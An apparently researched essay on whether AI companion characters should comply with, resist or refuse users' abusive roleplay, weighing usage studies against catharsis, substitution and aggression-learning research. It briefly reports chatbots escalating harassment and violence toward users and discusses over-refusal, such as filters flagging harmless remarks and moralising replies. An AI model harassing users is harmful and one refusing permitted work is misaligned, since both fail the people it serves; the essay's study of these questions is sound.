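# Should AI models play along with abusive roleplay? The evidence from aggression research

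## What abusive roleplay with an AI is and how often it happens

Abusive roleplay with an AI is an interactive story in which the user, speaking as a character, degrades, threatens, controls or hurts a character played by an AI model. Any chatbot that accepts a persona can take part, but companion and character apps such as Replika and Character.AI are built for conversation with invented characters. Roleplay of all kinds is a large part of what people do with language models. *State of AI* (2026) analyzed more than 100 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. It found that creative roleplay was far more popular than the common view of AI as an office tool would suggest.

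A mild case might involve a man who has talked for some months with Mara, a companion character who plays his wife. In the roleplay, he comes home and tells her that the flat is a mess and that she can't do the simplest thing right. Mara apologises and offers to clean up. He answers that she always says sorry and that nobody else would have her. Mara agrees, thanks him for staying, and asks how she can make it up to him.

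Mara is a compliant character, meaning an AI character that submits to or accepts mistreatment without objecting, leaving or imposing any consequence. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists much the same thing, which it calls "tolerance of abusive behavior", among the features of companion products that might damage users' relationships with people. A model can instead refuse, declining to produce or continue the content at all, or it can stay in the story and have Mara argue back or leave.

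People disagree about which of these a model should do, largely because they disagree about how such scenes affect the user. Some think the scenes give harmful impulses a safe outlet. Others think they are practice for real abuse, and still others think they are fiction with little effect either way. The dispute concerns adults and adult characters. It does not cover sexual content involving minors, which is prohibited regardless of any finding about aggression.

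Discussions of cruelty and chatbots often conflate writing dark fiction, abusing a character and insulting the assistant. The argument about playing along concerns the abuse of a character, as when a user speaks as a violent husband to a wife played by the model. He chooses the cruelty himself, in the first person, and the model replies to him as the wife. A novelist who asks a model for a chapter about a violent marriage is writing dark fiction. She decides what both spouses do, and may want the husband to face consequences later in the book. A user who calls an assistant an idiot for botching a spreadsheet is insulting it in his own voice, outside any story. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) puts such insults and other mistreatment of the assistant at 0.90% of user turns in 777,453 chat conversations.

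In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, a study of Character.AI, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) distinguish intimate roleplay, where the model acts as a partner in a relationship, from narrative exploration, where it is closer to a co-author. They note that the two overlap. A user can start by writing a scene and gradually begin playing a character in it.

Apps with one lasting character raise a different problem. Replika gives each user a single customised companion. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier research reporting that some users came to see theirs as a sentient partner with emotional needs. These users may no longer be acting out much of a story. Insulting the companion would then be close to insulting, in their own voice, something they half believe can feel it.

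Characters modelled on real people are an even harder case. Character.AI hosts versions of Elon Musk and of pop singers, and users can model characters on private individuals in the same way. A user who builds a character from a former partner's name, job and turns of phrase has a real target in mind, and the scene may be part of a grievance that exists outside the roleplay.

### How often it happens

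There is no good figure for how often users abuse characters. The available studies count something broader, usually "harmful" or "dark" content of any kind from either the user or the AI.

The best-known number comes from *Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025), which collected Reddit posts from January 2022 to December 2023 in forums for users of Replika, Character.AI, Chai and similar apps. Of the 107,033 images users had uploaded, 39,554 contained screenshots of chatbot conversations. A vision model transcribed these into more than 30,000 dialogues, with a median length of five turns. The researchers ran the dialogues through OpenAI's moderation tool, which scores text from 0 to 1 for categories such as harassment, violence, sexual content and self-harm. In 26.78% of the dialogues, at least one score passed 0.5, the level the paper calls extremely harmful.

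An affectionate sex scene, a confession of despair, or a threat from the chatbot to the user can pass the threshold. The finding therefore does not show that users abuse their companions in a quarter of conversations.

The paper also concludes that users overwhelmingly start the harmful exchanges and that chatbots follow, but its counts support a weaker claim. In the first visible turn, users account for more first instances of harassment (827, against 679 from chatbots) and violence (662 against 623). From the second turn on, chatbots have the higher count for harassment, violence and sexual content. The first visible turn is also not necessarily the start of the conversation, because users choose where to crop their screenshots.

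The finding that chatbots go along with abuse is firmer. Chu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 classify the replies to users' most harmful turns. It classed roughly 60–70% of replies to sexual and violent turns as playing along, and about 45% of replies to harassment. Refusals and deflections made up less than 10% in each case. The classification was rough, matching human judgement 61.3% of the time on a sample of 100, and the chatbots date from 2022 and 2023. The figures also don't measure how often characters submitted to the abuse, since a chatbot can continue a scene while its character resists. In one exchange in the paper, a user announces that he has murdered the character's whole family, and the character calls him a monster.

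A more basic problem is that people choose which conversations to post, and they are unlikely to post dull ones. Suppose, for illustration, that one conversation in a hundred were extreme and that users were 36 times as likely to post an extreme one as an ordinary one. About 27% of the posted conversations would then be extreme (36 / (36 + 99)). Forum users also seem to reward this kind of material, since humour and entertainment was the most prominent theme in the replies to harmful screenshots. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that their collection over-represents extreme exchanges.

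Reddit posts can also understate how much roleplay people do in private. *Me and My Bot* (2026) found that sexual roleplay was the main subject of fewer than 8% of the relationship posts in companion forums. But Zhang and colleagues asked Character.AI users for their chat histories and found romantic or intimate roleplay, which is a wider category, in 68.0% of sessions.

Those donated histories are probably a better source on dark roleplay as well. They came from 237 adults in the United States and cover 4,664 sessions, 30.7% of which contained what the researchers call risky and dark roleplay. The label is loose, with examples including an exchange of insults that begins with dietary choices, a romance that turns to murder, and a conversation about making methamphetamine. The donors also chose which conversations to hand over, so some may have left out the worst.

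Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Her*, avoided that last problem by building their own imitation of Character.AI and recording everything. Over seven days, 102 adults in Australia produced 17,305 pairs of messages, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged about 10% of the pairs for violence and 7% for harassment. These rates are a poor measure of how often people abuse the character. In the paper's example of violence, the participant and the character dismember an enemy together, and its example of harassment is a remark about "fat cats".

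These counts don't show who is doing what to whom. The Character.AI study is the most informative on that point. Users of the platform write and publish character profiles so that others can talk to the characters. Kieserman and colleagues collected 5,761,412 profiles between April and August 2025 and analysed 2,468 of them, 1,468 from among the most popular and 1,000 chosen at random.

| What the profile sets up | Popular characters | Random characters |
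|---|---|---|
| Intimate relationship with the user | 63% | 51% |
| Imbalance of power | 26% | 16% |
| Obsessive or controlling attachment | 18% | 9% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |

The user often plays the weaker part in these stories, such as the assistant of a celebrity chief executive or a debtor in the hands of the mafia. When there is violence, the character is more often violent toward the user than the other way around. One profile, with more than 23 million messages exchanged, describes a short-tempered partner who yells at and slaps "you". Kieserman compares the characters to fan fiction in *Love, Power and Fantasy in the Age of AI Companions*, NYU Tandon's own account of the research. The plots also resemble those of a familiar kind of romance novel.

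A profile sets only the starting point of a roleplay. A user can reverse roles with the mafia boss within a few messages, and the study did not look at conversations. The violence category is also broad, including characters who are merely described as ruthless or willing to kill to protect the user. Many of the platform's users at the time were probably teenagers (Character.AI announced in late October 2025 that it would ban under-18s), so the popular list may not reflect adult taste. Still, a good deal of dark roleplay clearly does not cast the user as the abuser. Someone who plays the frightened spouse is not acting out aggression, so research on the effects of doing so barely applies to her.

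### Terms for reading the evidence

Psychologists define aggression as behaviour intended to harm someone who wants to avoid the harm. Anger is a feeling, and although the two often occur together, a person can be furious without hurting anyone, and a robber can beat a stranger calmly. The distinction matters because someone who says "I feel better afterwards" is describing his anger or mood, which doesn't tell us how he will treat the next person who annoys him. By this definition, belittling Mara is aggression only if there is someone there to harm. Otherwise it is an imitation of aggression, and the practical question is how the imitation affects real aggression.

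Catharsis is the claim that expressing or acting out anger or aggression lowers it afterwards. Rehearsal is the claim that acting out aggression strengthens the habits, attitudes and scripts behind it. A script is a learned sequence such as "she answers back, so I shout". The two claims predict opposite effects on the same person an hour or a year later, so an experiment can test them against each other.

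Substitution is the separate claim that a fictional outlet takes the place of real offending, whether or not it lowers the impulse. A man who spends the evening bullying a character instead of his girlfriend has substituted, even if he is as inclined to bully her as before. Substitution could therefore be true even if catharsis is false. It could also be true alongside rehearsal, if the roleplay reduces harm tonight but strengthens the habit by next year. Testing substitution requires data on what people do outside the laboratory, such as crime figures.

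Carry-over occurs when the way someone treats a machine changes how they treat people. Rehearsal through a chatbot would be one form of it, but carry-over could also be good if being polite to a machine made people kinder.

Researchers express the strength of a result as an effect size. The usual measure for a difference between two groups is *d*, the gap between the group averages divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person's score lies from the average. Suppose one group of volunteers insults a character and another chats with it about the weather, and everyone then chooses how loud a blast of noise to give a stranger, on a scale from 1 to 10. If the averages are 5.4 and 5.0 and the standard deviation is 2, then *d* is 0.4 ÷ 2, or 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. With a *d* of 0.2, about 58% of the insulting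 group would score above the other group's average, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Some papers report *g*, which is *d* corrected for small samples.

The correlation *r* measures how strongly two quantities vary together. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relationship. On Character.AI, the number of likes a character has and the number of messages people exchange with it correlate at 0.72, so characters with more likes strongly tend to have more messages. Correlations in research on aggression are generally much smaller. For two groups of equal size, *r* converts to *d* by the formula *d* = 2*r*/√(1 − *r*²), so an *r* of 0.10 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.20.

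A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate. The standard method weights each study's effect size by its precision, so a study of 2,000 people counts far more than a study of 40. The combined estimate is more precise than any single study's, but any flaws in those studies carry over to it.

Publication bias, which arises when studies with positive results are published more often than those without, can greatly distort a meta-analysis. Suppose the true *d* is 0.2 and many teams each test it with two groups of 50. Their results will vary widely by chance, and only about one team in six will get a positive result that is statistically significant at the usual threshold. Those teams will report an average *d* of about 0.5. If journals publish only their papers, even a careful meta-analysis of the published studies will find an effect more than twice its real size.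 Analysts look for signs of this bias, such as small studies with suspiciously larger effects than big ones, and they disagree about how well the available corrections work.

If people who abuse characters turn out to be more aggressive in daily life, the roleplay may have made them so, or aggressive people may be the ones who choose it. A correlation alone cannot show which. Zhang and colleagues met the same problem when they found that Character.AI users who came mainly for companionship reported lower well-being. They note that unhappy people may be more likely to look for a companion there. Surveys that follow the same people over time help somewhat, because they can account for how aggressive each person was at the start.

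Random assignment rules out selection as an explanation. When a coin toss decides who insults the character, the two groups differ only by chance beforehand, so a reliable difference afterwards must come from the task. But no ethics board would let a researcher wait for a real assault, so experiments rely on mild stand-ins like the noise blast, usually within minutes of the task. Most studies of real violence can't use random assignment.

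## The case for playing along

People who think a model should play along often start by arguing that the model can't be hurt. *Men Are Creating AI Girlfriends and Then Verbally Abusing Them* (Bardhan, 2022) covered Replika users who had begun posting their abuse of their companions on Reddit. The experts interviewed for it said that a chatbot has no consciousness and that nothing a user does can harm it. If they are right, the decision to play along should depend on how the roleplay affects the user and the people around him.

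Defenders of playing along have several reasons for thinking that its effect is harmless or even good, and they tend not to distinguish between them. Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's founder, told the website Jezebel that it may help users to have somewhere to "take out your anger or play out your darker fantasies". Her reason, which *Artificial intimacy is taking over the dating world* also quotes, was that "you're not going to do this behavior in your life". She could mean that the roleplay reduces users' anger, that it replaces abuse at home, or that people keep fantasy separate from real life. Evidence against one of these claims may not count against the others.

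### Catharsis

Catharsis comes from the Greek word for cleansing. Aristotle wrote in the *Poetics* that tragedy arouses pity and fear and so brings about a *katharsis* of such emotions. Jonathan Lear notes in *Katharsis* that philosophers and critics since the Renaissance have tried to work out what he meant. The most common modern reading is purgation, meaning that the audience gets rid of the emotions by feeling them. Other scholars think tragedy teaches people to feel pity and fear in the right measure, or to understand them better. On any of these readings, Aristotle was writing about spectators and did not claim that playing a tyrant makes anyone less tyrannical.

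The modern idea owes more to two Viennese physicians, Josef Breuer and Sigmund Freud. In 1893 they published a short paper on hysteria, then a common diagnosis for physical symptoms with no physical cause. *Studies on Hysteria*, which reprints the paper, describes patients with tics, paralyses and chronic vomiting. Breuer and Freud reported that each symptom disappeared once the patient recalled the event behind it, felt the original emotion again and put it into words, and that recalling the event without the emotion almost never worked.

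They explained this by supposing that a strong emotion normally leaves through some reaction, anything from crying to revenge. If the person suppresses the reaction, the emotion stays attached to the memory. Revenge gives full relief, but "language serves as a substitute for action" and works almost as well.

This fits some roleplay. A man whose manager humiliated him could tell a character playing the manager what he held back at work. It fits the bullying of Mara less well, since she doesn't represent anyone who hurt the user, and it does not fit a user who is calm and enjoys dominating her. Breuer and Freud also thought that people could deal with a humiliation by putting the facts right and remembering their own worth. Their evidence was a set of cases with no comparison group. They considered whether patients got better because they expected to. They dismissed this partly because their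 first case, from 1881, came before physicians took an interest in suggestion, but a patient can expect to get better even if her doctor has no theory about it.

The zoologist Konrad Lorenz gave the version closest to the everyday idea of letting off steam. In his 1963 book *On Aggression*, he argued that aggression is an instinct that builds up even without provocation, and that suppressing it is dangerous. Slater (1967) retells one of his examples in a review also titled *On Aggression*. If an aquarium keeper leaves a single breeding pair of cichlids alone in a tank, he may find the female torn to pieces a few days later. If he puts a second pair behind a glass partition, the fish threaten their neighbours and leave their own mates alone. Lorenz noticed that when weed clouded the glass, a male would start to turn on his mate. Once the glass was cleaned, the male clashed furiously but harmlessly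 with his neighbour and left his mate alone again.

On this view, an AI character is a substitute target for aggression, like the fish behind the glass. Lorenz hoped for research on discharging aggression at substitute objects, recommended sport, and expected attempts to suppress aggression by moral prohibition to fail. Rage rooms, where customers pay to smash crockery and old printers, are based on much the same theory.

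The fish do not show that pressure builds up, though, because a male may just attack a rival when he can see one. Niko Tinbergen, another founder of the study of animal behaviour, rejected the pressure model, and it has few defenders now.

The catharsis theory can be tested. Researchers could make people angry, then randomly assign half of them to abuse a compliant character and half to do something neutral. If the theory is right, the first group should treat the next person less aggressively than the second group does. Psychologists have run similar experiments for decades, with other outlets for the anger, and the results mostly go against the theory.

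Users' own accounts can't settle the matter. One man told Bardhan that he routinely insulted his Replika, apologised the next day and went back to pleasant conversation. Lorenz might have seen this as pressure building up again after each release. The pattern also closely resembles the cycle of cruelty and apology in abusive relationships, and the man could have felt relieved each time under either explanation.

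### Substitution

Someone abusing a fictional victim is not harming a real one at that moment, whether or not the roleplay changes his impulses. *Men are creating AI girlfriends, verbally abusing them, and bragging about it* (Taylor, 2022) quotes a Reddit user who worried that practising abuse might lead to real abuse, but still thought it far better to abuse a chatbot than a person. Kuyda's remark about what users won't do in their lives can be read the same way.

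If abusive roleplay substitutes for real abuse, people should commit less abuse after gaining access to the roleplay and more after losing it. Replika came close to testing this in 2023 when it restricted sexual roleplay, which Fortune (2023) reported had angered a small but devoted group of users. If the roleplay had been keeping some of them from offending, they should have offended more in the following months. But checking this would require records of how they behaved at home, which an app doesn't have. The closest available data are on pornography and sex crime, and researchers disagree about what they show.

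Substitution is more plausible for some kinds of abuse than for others. A person who wants the experience of frightening somebody might get enough of it from a character. But much partner abuse is about controlling a particular woman, including her money, her phone and whom she sees, and bullying Mara doesn't give a man that control. He may also lose his temper with his wife over dinner, without considering the app as an alternative.

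Even if roleplay replaces real abuse for some users, it may still increase abuse overall. Suppose 1,000 men bully characters, and 50 of them would otherwise hurt a partner this year. If the roleplay stops 10 of those 50 but leads 2% of the other 950 to become abusive, it adds 19 abusers, and the total rises from 50 to 59. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a few sincere reports of "it keeps me from doing it for real" could all be true while the practice did net harm.

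### Only a story

Defenders of the argument from fiction think abusive roleplay leaves the user much as he was. They don't claim it benefits him, so they only need it to have no effect. An experiment in which venting makes no difference to later aggression supports their view, though it counts against catharsis.

Adults have long written and enjoyed fiction about cruelty. Euripides has Medea murder her children, and Shakespeare has Titus Andronicus bake a woman's sons in a pie and serve it to her. Few people think these plays make their audiences more dangerous. If roleplay with Mara is the same sort of thing, it is hard to see why it should need special justification.

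Some philosophers think it is the same sort of thing. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that a chatbot's words are literally meaningless and have meaning only within a game of make-believe. Krueger and Roberts (2024), in *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions*, describe users as pretending that the artificial agent has a life of its own. Roberts has since used this idea to explain why people who are fond of a chatbot will still wipe its memory or switch it off without much guilt. He says in Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt* that they know "little is at stake, morally speaking".

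These philosophers' account supports the claim that the user knows Mara is invented, though none of them set out to defend abusive roleplay. Knowing that she is invented doesn't guarantee that the cruelty has no effect outside the story, since people cry at films they know are fiction. *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* (2025) accepts that the comparison with interactive fiction is illuminating, but argues that it doesn't resolve the ethical worries about chatbots, including emotional dependency and exploitation.

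The make-believe account also fits some users better than others. One man boasted to Bardhan that he had threatened to uninstall the app and that his companion "begged me not to". That threat was aimed at the software and doesn't fit a story about a husband and wife, so it is not obvious that he was playing a character when he made it.

The argument therefore depends on evidence that behaviour doesn't change. Lima and Morisseau (2025) come closest to making this case in *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*, although their subject is insults to voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa. They suggest that many of the insults are playful or a harmless way to release tension, and they find little evidence that people go on to treat other people the same way. They cite a 2008 study in which users of Jabberwacky, an early chatbot, insulted it more often and more viciously than people insult one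 another. The researchers concluded that the users knew their words were harmless. A 2018 study did find that people who were abusive toward robots were also more abusive in their tweets generally, but the researchers' explanation was that some people are more antisocial than others, whoever they are talking to.

Lima and Morisseau compare the worry about chatbots to the worry about violent video games, which they think researchers have largely reassessed. Sceptics such as the psychologist Christopher Ferguson have reported that the games have little or no effect on players' aggression. If hours of simulated killing don't make people more aggressive, a few cruel messages probably don't either. Lima and Morisseau are more cautious about sexism. They think that insults to a female-voiced assistant could spread bad norms when other people are listening, and that a submissive reply can make the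 abuse seem normal.

If a randomised experiment reliably showed that people who had abused a character treated others worse afterwards, that would count against the argument from fiction. A null result counts in the argument's favour only if the study is large. If a study with 50 people in each group found exactly no difference, the 95% confidence interval for the effect size (*d*) would still run from about −0.4 to 0.4. Narrowing that range to between −0.1 and 0.1 would require about 770 people in each group.

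#### Reading cruelty and performing it

The obvious objection is that a roleplayer performs the cruelty, whereas someone reading a cruel novel doesn't. The audience only watches the revenge Shakespeare wrote for Titus. The man talking to Mara came up with the line that nobody else would have her and typed it in the first person, and then she thanked him. Even Roberts, who defends the comparison with fiction, calls these stories distinctive because they are interactive and involve the user's own self.

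Defenders reply that actors and game players perform cruelty too. An actor playing Othello may smother Desdemona eight times a week. A player of *Grand Theft Auto* chooses whom to run over, and players of tabletop roleplaying games improvise a villain's threats to their friends. People don't generally think this practice turns any of them into murderers.

The reply works against the claim that performing cruelty is harmful in itself, but it works less well for the particular case of Mara. The actor says someone else's lines to a colleague who has agreed to the scene, and both go home afterwards. The game player makes his own choices, but pressing a button to fire a rifle is very unlike firing one, whereas telling a character that she is useless takes the same words as telling a wife. The tabletop villain is probably the best comparison, since he invents his own cruelty and speaks it aloud,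 but he does so among friends who would notice if he started to mean it. Null findings about games therefore make it more likely that abusive roleplay has no effect, but they fall far short of establishing it.

#### Autonomy

Many defenders would accept playing along without proof that it has zero effect. Under John Stuart Mill's principle that society may restrain an adult only to prevent harm to others, whoever wants to restrict a private fantasy must prove that it causes such harm. Disgust isn't enough. Most societies also tolerate pleasures that measurably harm other people, such as alcohol, so a very small effect might not justify a ban.

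This is a strong argument against making abusive roleplay illegal, but a weaker one about what a company's model should write. A novelist who turns down a commission for a torture scene hasn't violated anyone's freedom, and a company whose model won't play a compliant victim hasn't obviously done so either. The argument is stronger if a few companies supply most of the tools people write with, because their refusals then work like a general rule.

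### Positive uses

Some people have a good reason to want an abusive scene. A woman who has left a violent husband might want to practise telling him that she isn't coming back, with a model that plays him convincingly. Therapists have long used staged scenes. The psychiatrist Jacob Moreno began developing psychodrama in New York in 1925. In psychodrama, people act out situations from their own lives and then reflect on what they did. They do this with a therapist and usually a group, but a woman practising alone with an app has neither to help her if the scene goes badly.

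Psychiatrists already see some value in using companion apps for gentler kinds of practice. Psychiatric Times (2026) describes the apps as a safe place for people with social anxiety or autism to practise conversation and regulate their emotions. One woman in New York Magazine's *The Man of Your Dreams* used her AI boyfriend to cope with a real boyfriend who was verbally abusive.

A novelist can find out how a controlling husband talks by playing him for an hour, with the model as his wife, and seeing where the conversation goes. If the model breaks character to recommend a helpline, the hour is wasted. The novelist may even need the wife to submit, if the chapter is about a woman who has learned to give in to her husband.

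Some people also act out abuse because they enjoy the fantasy. Couples who act out domination agree on limits beforehand and have a word that stops the scene, and few people now regard this as abuse. A user alone with a model can also stop at any time. Character profiles on Character.AI suggest that many users prefer the weaker role. A rule against abusive scenes would exclude them as well as the users who want to play the bully.

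Researchers could test the therapeutic case. Survivors who rehearse a confrontation should cope better with a real one, or at least feel less distress, than survivors still waiting to try it. If they do no better, or the scenes bring back the trauma, the therapeutic case fails. The case for writers and for fantasy would still hold, because it depends on what people want to do, not on whether they benefit from it.

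The therapeutic argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that abusive roleplay is only a story. If a shy man can learn from a chatbot how to talk to women, then habits practised with a machine can carry over to people, and it isn't clear why only the good ones would. Kuyda has taken both positions. She told Fortune that romance with an AI can be "a great stepping stone" to human relationships, but she expects the anger that users take out on it to stay in the app. She could be right if carry-over depends on the user's intent. The shy man wants to use his new skill outside the app, while the man who bullies Mara may have no such wish. But that is a guess, and it needs its own evidence.

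### The costs of refusing

Someone who rejects everything above can still think that refusal does more harm than good, because refusal rules catch many people who are doing nothing wrong. The moderation tool that Deng and colleagues used flagged a remark about "fat cats" as harassment, and a model that refused whatever such a tool flagged would turn away people who were only criticizing bankers.

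Lima and Morisseau think lecturing can backfire even when the user has been abusive. People who feel controlled often do more of the forbidden thing to reassert their freedom, which psychologists call reactance. Their example is an Alexa feature that Amazon's Italian branch launched with the charity ActionAid in 2024. The feature answered insults by explaining that they were sexist and citing data on how verbal abuse harms women. Lima and Morisseau expect such replies to be counterproductive and would prefer a flat one, such as "This could be misinterpreted".

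Their evidence is thin. It consists mainly of the general theory and a study of 1,486 Chinese students, who found overtly positive portrayals of gender patronising. That study didn't test chatbots' replies to abuse. But their prediction is easy to test. Users who get a lecture should send more abuse in their next messages than users who get a neutral reply or a plain refusal. If lectured users send less, the worry about reactance is misplaced.

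A refused user can also go elsewhere. Rödder (2026), in *AI Can't Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One*, counts more than 300 active companion apps, and anyone with a good enough computer can run a model at home with no company involved. On this argument, a strict rule at a careful company hardly reduces abusive roleplay and instead moves it to careless companies. The users who bother to move are probably the most committed, and may be the ones a careful company would most want to monitor.

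The argument holds only if most refused users carry on somewhere else. They may instead change the subject, since small obstacles often put people off, and a user with months of shared history with Mara may not want to start again with a new character. It also matters what the careful company would have done for the users it kept. A user is worse off for leaving if the company would have noticed that he had started describing his actual girlfriend and asked him about her, but not if it would only have supplied the same compliant character as other companies.

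Reactance and the move to other apps are reasons for a model not to refuse or preach, but they give little support to making its characters compliant. A model can avoid refusing and preaching and still have Mara tell her husband to clean the flat himself. A defender of compliance would also have to argue that users would find a defiant Mara as off-putting as a refusal. That may be true of a man who wants her to submit, but a novelist might well prefer her defiant.

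## The case for declining or resisting

People who object to compliant characters mostly think the user learns something from them. He may learn what to say when he wants to hurt someone, or he may learn that saying it works. If the harm comes from practising the words, a model should decline the scene, because the user practises them however the character responds. If the harm comes from seeing the character apologise, the scene can go on as long as the apologies stop. A few philosophers also think enjoying the cruelty is bad in itself, even for a user who learns nothing.

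### Learning from a doll

According to the psychologist Albert Bandura's social learning theory, people learn aggression as they do other social behaviour, by watching others and by seeing what happens when they try it themselves. *Transmission of Aggression Through Imitation of Aggressive Models* (Bandura, Ross and Ross, 1961) provides the theory's best-known evidence, from a test of 72 children at Stanford's nursery school whose average age was just over four. A third of the children made potato prints while an adult across the room attacked a five-foot inflatable clown called a Bobo doll. Because any child might punch such a doll, the adult also did more unusual things, such as sitting on it to punch its nose, hitting its head with a mallet and shouting "Sock him in the nose". Another third saw an adult who ignored the doll and played quietly with construction toys, and the rest saw no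 adult.

The experimenter then slightly annoyed each child by offering some attractive toys and taking them back after about two minutes. She led the child to another room with a smaller Bobo doll, a mallet and other toys. Observers scored the child's behavior for the next 20 minutes. Boys who had watched a man attack a Bobo doll scored 25.8 on average for copying his physical attacks, compared with 2.0 for boys who had seen no adult. About 70% of the children who hadn't seen an attack copied nothing.

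Critics object that a Bobo doll is made to be hit, and that hitting it isn't aggression as psychologists define it, because nobody gets hurt. Macmillan's *Bandura's Bobo Doll*, a narrated film of a later version of the experiment, gives the standard reply that tests of learning normally use simulated targets, and that nobody would check a bombardier's training by having him bomb San Francisco. The researchers wanted to know whether children had learned new ways of attacking, so they looked mainly at the unusual acts and ignored ordinary punches.

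This is a good reply as far as learning goes. But bombardiers train in order to bomb real places, and the experiment doesn't show whether any of these children would have hit a playmate with a mallet. The children had learned one particular style of attack, but they weren't clearly more aggressive in general. Bandura and colleagues found no reliable difference between children who had seen the attack and children who had seen no adult in how much they punched the doll, played with toy guns or made up hostile acts of their own.

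In abusive roleplay the user usually makes up the attack himself, so he mainly learns from Mara how people respond to it. Bandura's 1965 follow-up is more relevant to that. He showed children a film of the attack with one of three endings: another adult rewarded the attacker with sweets and praise, another adult scolded and spanked him, or nothing happened. Children who saw the punishment copied the attack less. Those who saw no consequence copied it about as much as those who saw a reward. When Bandura then offered all the children treats for showing him what the attacker had done, the groups did equally well, so the children who had seen the punishment had also learned the attack but had been holding back.

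A compliant character resembles the film with no consequence, and Mara's thanks are closer to the film with the reward. Social learning theory therefore predicts that a user will be less inclined to repeat the abuse if the character objects, although he will still know how to do it. This supports having the character resist. It supports refusing the roleplay mainly where the model would be teaching the user something, for example by suggesting ways to cut a partner off from her friends that he hadn't thought of.

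### The General Aggression Model

*Human Aggression* (Anderson and Bushman, 2002) combines social learning with several other theories in the General Aggression Model, which describes what happens in a single encounter and how the effects of many encounters accumulate. Suppose a man who often bullies Mara comes home to find that his real girlfriend has forgotten to pay a bill.

The general aggression model starts with a person's temperament, beliefs and habits, and with the situation he is in. Provocation is perhaps the most important single cause of aggression, and alcohol strengthens its effect. Together these inputs have three connected effects on him. Hostile thoughts come to him more easily, he feels angry, and his body becomes aroused. The arousal may be unrelated to the provocation. If his heart is still racing from a run, he may mistake that for anger.

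He then interprets what has happened, at first automatically. He might decide that she doesn't care about their money. If he has the time and attention, and if this first interpretation matters to him and leaves him dissatisfied, he will think again and perhaps remember that she has been working late all week. Thinking again can also make him angrier if it brings back old grievances. If he doesn't think again, he acts on impulse. What he does affects how she responds, and her response is part of the next encounter.

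According to Anderson and Bushman, each rehearsal of a script links it to more ideas in memory and strengthens its existing links, so more things bring it to mind, and more easily. Even a few rehearsals can change what people expect and intend. After fifty scenes with Mara, the man might see the unpaid bill and think of the sequence "she slips up, I belittle her, she says sorry" before he thinks of anything kinder. He may also expect it to work. People who believe that an aggressive act will get them what they want are much more likely to choose it, and Mara's apology in every scene has reinforced that belief.

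According to the model, such changes become part of someone's personality over the years. Other people's reactions then make the problem worse. Peaceful friends drift away, and the person spends more time with people who are just as aggressive.

This model of aggression predicts that hostile thoughts will come more easily just after an abusive roleplay scene, whereas catharsis theory predicts relief. It also predicts that someone who repeats such scenes for months will slowly become more aggressive, especially in situations that resemble the scenes and when they are too tired or drunk to reconsider their first reaction. If users randomly assigned to a year of these scenes ended up no more aggressive than users assigned to something else, it would be hard to argue that the model applies to roleplay.

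Taken at face value, this is an argument for declining the scene or steering the story elsewhere. A defiant Mara would no longer teach the man that bullying works, but he would still be rehearsing the first two steps of the script, and her defiance might provoke him to rehearse more of it. Someone who thinks most of the harm comes from expecting bullying to succeed could consider resistance enough.

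It is less clear from the model whether a script learned in one place will be used in another. Anderson and Bushman note that scripts can include conditions. For example, a person's script for being insulted might call for retaliation only when he is very angry or not very afraid. He could presumably also learn a script that applies only inside an app, but the model gives no way to predict whether a given user will. The long-term claims also rely heavily on studies of children and violent television, and psychologists dispute how much that research shows.

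### Machines that seem to have minds

A user can confine a script to the app only if he keeps machines and people apart in his mind. The Princeton psychologists Guingrich and Graziano (2024), in *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence*, argue that this is harder than it sounds. People use mental models, called schemas, to make sense of things and decide how to treat them. In Guingrich and Graziano's account, when a machine talks and behaves like a person, users automatically treat it as having a mind, whether or not it is conscious, and this activates their schema for people. Habits they practise while that schema is active can then carry over to people.

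The user's stated beliefs may not matter much, either. Guingrich and Graziano describe a 2019 experiment by Banks in which 469 people judged an agent named Ray that was either a human or one of three machines. People explained a humanlike machine's behaviour by crediting it with thoughts, but this did not correlate with whether they said Ray had a mind.

That is a problem for the argument from fiction, which relies on the user knowing that Mara is invented. He might sincerely say that she isn't real and still respond to her as he habitually responds to people. But readers of novels also explain characters' actions by their thoughts, because otherwise they couldn't follow the plot. Crediting Mara with thoughts may just be part of following the story.

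Guingrich and Graziano consider two ways in which behaviour towards AI might carry over to people. In "relief", doing something to an AI makes a person do less of it to people, and in "practice", it makes them do more. Relief here covers both catharsis and substitution. They discuss a proposal by Luria and colleagues, who in 2020 designed objects for people to vent their feelings on, including a cushion that vibrates harder the more sharp tools the user sticks into it. The idea was that a target gives more relief if it reacts, and by that reasoning an AI character should give much more relief than a cushion.

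The two psychologists think practice is more likely. They cite laboratory research on catharsis and several studies of families with voice assistants. In one, Garg and Sengupta followed 18 families for an average of 58 weeks. One parent reported that their son would start shouting when he felt ignored, apparently because shouting worked on the Google device.

The family studies are weak evidence about adults and fiction. They rely partly on what parents noticed, and small children shout for many reasons. The boy also used the same method on both the device and his parent to get a response. A man acting out a marriage with Mara may not want the same thing from his wife. Guingrich and Graziano acknowledge that there is little data on how such systems affect users psychologically.

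Their argument makes the distinctive prediction that carry-over should increase with how much of a mind the user sees in the character. They cite a study by Stein and colleagues, in which 134 people attributed more mind to a robot with a woman's face than to a text chatbot, even when told that the robot ran on a simple program. A companion with a face, a voice and months of shared memories should therefore have a larger effect than a text-only character someone talks to for one evening. Users who half believe that their Replika is sentient should show the largest effect.

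Guingrich and Graziano favor products that ignore, confront or correct abuse. Siri once answered "You're a slut" with "I'd blush if I could", and Apple later changed the reply to "I will not respond to that". Guingrich and Graziano dismiss punishing users, remarking that the first politician to propose it would lose their career. They also suggest that a body like the US Food and Drug Administration could test the psychological effects of new AI systems before release.

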